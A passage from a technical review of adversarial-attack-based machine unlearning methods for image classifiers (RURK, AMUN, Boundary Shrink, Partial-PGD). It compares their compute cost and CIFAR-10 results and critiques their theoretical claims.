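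They describe the running time as rising from O(N) with noise to O(N × v) with FGSM or PGD, where N is the number of epochs and v is the number of copies per image. This leaves out the number of attack steps. With one copy per image, it implies that ten-step PGD takes about as long as noise, although PGD needs 13 passes instead of 3. The time can grow quickly because each copy needs its own attack steps. Six copies with ten steps each need 68 passes per batch, or 136 units over two epochs, which is the same as retraining.

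Extra copies seem unnecessary, at least with noise. When Hsu and colleagues used one to four noisy copies on small CIFAR-5, the average gap stayed between 2.60 and 2.84.

RURK also repeats much of its search. On CIFAR-10, an epoch has 38,000 retained images and 2,000 forgotten ones, so the algorithm uses each forgotten image about 19 times and runs a new attack on it each time. Attacking each image once per epoch and reusing the resulting copies would take much less computation, although some copies would be out of date by the end of the epoch.

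### When unlearning goes too far

RURK cannot detect when the model has become as bad at recognising the altered copies as a retrained model would be. With its default noise, it goes well past this point on CIFAR-10:

| τ | Copies wrong, original (%) | Copies wrong, retrained (%) | Copies wrong, RURK (%) | Disagreement with retrained, original (%) | Disagreement with retrained, RURK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
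| 0 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.0125 | 0.6 | 14.8 | 23.3 | 14.6 | 24.0 |
| 0.0188 | 3.5 | 18.3 | 36.3 | 17.6 | 33.6 |
| 0.0314 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 61.9 | 25.9 | 53.1 |

Without noise, the RURK model makes about as many errors as the retrained one. At the highest noise level, it gets 62% of the copies wrong, compared with 27% for the retrained model. It also disagrees with the retrained model on 53% of the copies, about twice as many as the original model does. The original model, which has not unlearned anything, is closer to the retrained model than RURK is at every noise level.

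This fragility could reveal which images the model has forgotten. Someone could add noise to many airplane photographs and submit them to the model. If a few lose the label "airplane" much more often than the rest, those few may have been named in a deletion request. The test requires neither gradients nor a retrained model. How well it would work depends on how the RURK model handles noisy copies of other airplanes, which Hsu and colleagues do not report. If the model is equally fragile on all airplanes, the forgotten ones won't stand out, but the unlearning has damaged the whole class.

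The large penalty on the unaltered images may cause more of this fragility than the penalty on the noisy copies. The effect is much weaker on small CIFAR-5, where the two penalties have equal weight. At τ = 0.0314, the RURK model gets 41% of the copies wrong, and the retrained model gets 31% wrong. The two tests also differ in their training data and number of updates, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

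Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above 1, and they accept the higher disagreement as a natural trade-off when there are several classes.

A low ratio may or may not be acceptable, depending on the risk. If a former customer wants a face-recognition payment system to stop accepting their face, a model that rejects too many altered photographs is safer than one that accepts them. But unusual rejections are a problem if the customer wants to hide that they were ever enrolled. The formal definition of unlearning treats both errors alike, because either makes the unlearned model distinguishable from a retrained one.

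Hsu and colleagues identify a related theoretical trade-off. If RURK added random noise to each weight update, as noisy gradient descent does, it could satisfy a guarantee based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The strength of the guarantee would depend on how sharply the loss can change with the weights. They argue that a larger τ makes these changes sharper, which increases ε and makes unlearned models easier to distinguish from retrained ones.

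Hsu and colleagues' argument relies on the doubtful claim that the loss on attacked copies rises as the permitted radius grows. This is true of an attack that maximises the loss, but RURK's search minimises it, and a larger radius can't raise the minimum. The trade-off may still exist, but the experiments don't measure it. The RURK models they tested were updated without noise, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

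### Training on the nearest mistake

An attack can also help a model unlearn without forcing it to get the forgotten images wrong. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes one such method, AMUN (Adversarial Machine Unlearning). A retrained model is about as accurate on the forgotten images as on test images, but less confident on them than on the images it trained on. AMUN therefore tries to lower the model's confidence on the forgotten images.

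For each forgotten image, AMUN searches for the nearest altered copy that the model mislabels. It runs 50 steps of PGD within a small ℓ₂ radius and doubles the radius until the label changes. Suppose the model labels an altered airplane "bird". AMUN adds this copy to the training data with the label "bird" and usually keeps the original image with the label "airplane". The model now has to give different labels to two nearly identical images, which makes it less confident about the original. Other images should be largely unaffected, because the change is local and the model already labelled the copy "bird".

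In one test, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny replaced each adversarial copy, which lies in a computed direction from the forgotten image, with a point equally far away in a random direction, and gave it the same wrong label. Fine-tuning on these random points reduced test accuracy more than fine-tuning on the adversarial copies did, especially without the retain set. This is good evidence that the computed direction helps preserve accuracy, but the test doesn't measure residual knowledge.

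In the main experiment, each method unlearned a random 10% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the average gap from a retrained model, with and without access to the retain set:

| Method | 10%, with retain set | 50%, with retain set | 10%, without | 50%, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| SalUn | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
| Random labels | 1.74 | 1.38 | 4.31 | 4.29 |
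| Boundary Shrink | 3.48 | 32.01 | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Each result averages 27 runs, and AMUN's standard deviations are at most 0.13 points, so this ranking is much more reliable than the one for RURK. This comparison does not include RURK, and its gaps were calculated with a stronger membership attack, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

The way a method uses an attack can greatly affect its results. Like AMUN, Boundary Shrink uses an attack, but only to choose a wrong label, which it attaches to the original forgotten image. With access to the retain set, Boundary Shrink has a gap of 32 points after unlearning half the data, compared with 0.33 for AMUN.

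### Does a cheaper attack work as well?

*AMUN* (2025), which introduced the method, also tests a variant of FGSM in place of PGD. The comparison includes a separate search for the best settings, so it is fairer to the weaker attack than the RURK experiment was to FGSM and PGD. The FGSM variant finds wrongly labelled copies, but they are much farther from the forgotten images than PGD's. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny concludes that weaker attacks such as FGSM make AMUN less effective, although it still outperforms earlier methods.

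The distance matters because the model can easily give different labels to two images that are far apart, so it can fit both without becoming much less confident about the original. According to *AMUN*, the more distant copies work better when fine-tuning leaves out the original forgotten images. Test accuracy doesn't fall noticeably with the FGSM variant, so its main weakness is in forgetting.

A theorem in the thesis gives another reason to want nearby copies. It bounds the squared distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models after one fine-tuning step:

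(distance after)² ≤ (distance before)² + (2/β)(Lδ − C).

Here δ is the distance from the forgotten image to its altered copy, L limits how quickly the model's output changes with the input, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the weights. C is larger when the attack is stronger and when its result also fools the retrained model. If L = 2 and C = 1, a copy at distance 0.3 gives Lδ − C = −0.4, so the theorem guarantees that the unlearned model moves closer to the retrained one. At distance 0.8 the value is +0.6, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof assumes a convex loss, so it only suggests what to expect from a deep network.

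FGSM's advantage over PGD is speed. To unlearn 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 50-step PGD needs 250,000 gradient calculations for each radius it tries on the whole forget set. This is roughly as much computation as five training epochs, and trying four radii would take up to 20 epochs' worth. FGSM takes only one step, so it needs a tenth of an epoch per radius. The saving would be smaller if PGD took ten steps, the number *AMUN* gives in the caption for its comparison with FGSM. These figures cover only the search, not the fine-tuning that follows.

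AMUN searches for adversarial copies before fine-tuning, while RURK searches for every batch, so even a slow attack can be practical for AMUN when few images need forgetting. AMUN can also reuse earlier computations. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested five successive deletion requests, each for 2% of the data. Computing all the adversarial copies on the original model worked only slightly worse than recomputing them after each request. Copies computed on a similar model were also effective.

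Another way to save time is to attack only part of the network. Kim, Lee and Woo (2023), in *Layer Attack Unlearning*, argue that ordinary PGD slows unlearning considerably because every step calculates gradients through all the layers. Their Partial-PGD instead passes each image through the earlier layers once and then alters the resulting features, using only the final layer's gradients:

fₖ₊₁ = Π(fₖ + α · sign(∇f loss(f, y))).

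The final layer of ResNet-18 performs about 5,000 multiplications for ten classes, while the whole network performs hundreds of millions. Extra attack steps therefore take almost no time. After the attack, Kim and colleagues train the final layer to give the forgotten class the labels the attack found. They report better accuracy and speed than earlier methods across three image datasets.

Kim and colleagues' method for class unlearning saves time, but it never changes the earlier layers. As with EU-k, the features therefore still contain whatever the network learned from the forgotten images. An attack on features may also produce values that no real image would, so it doesn't search for the kind of altered images that r measures.

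Some methods reduce residual traces without attacking inputs. Xiao et al. propose one that first removes traces of the forgotten data from the deeper layers and then stabilises training. They report that it lowers their own privacy attack's accuracy to nearly chance, using 2–12% of the compute needed for full retraining. By the pass counts above, RURK falls within the same range with noise, FGSM or five-step PGD, but not with ten-step PGD.
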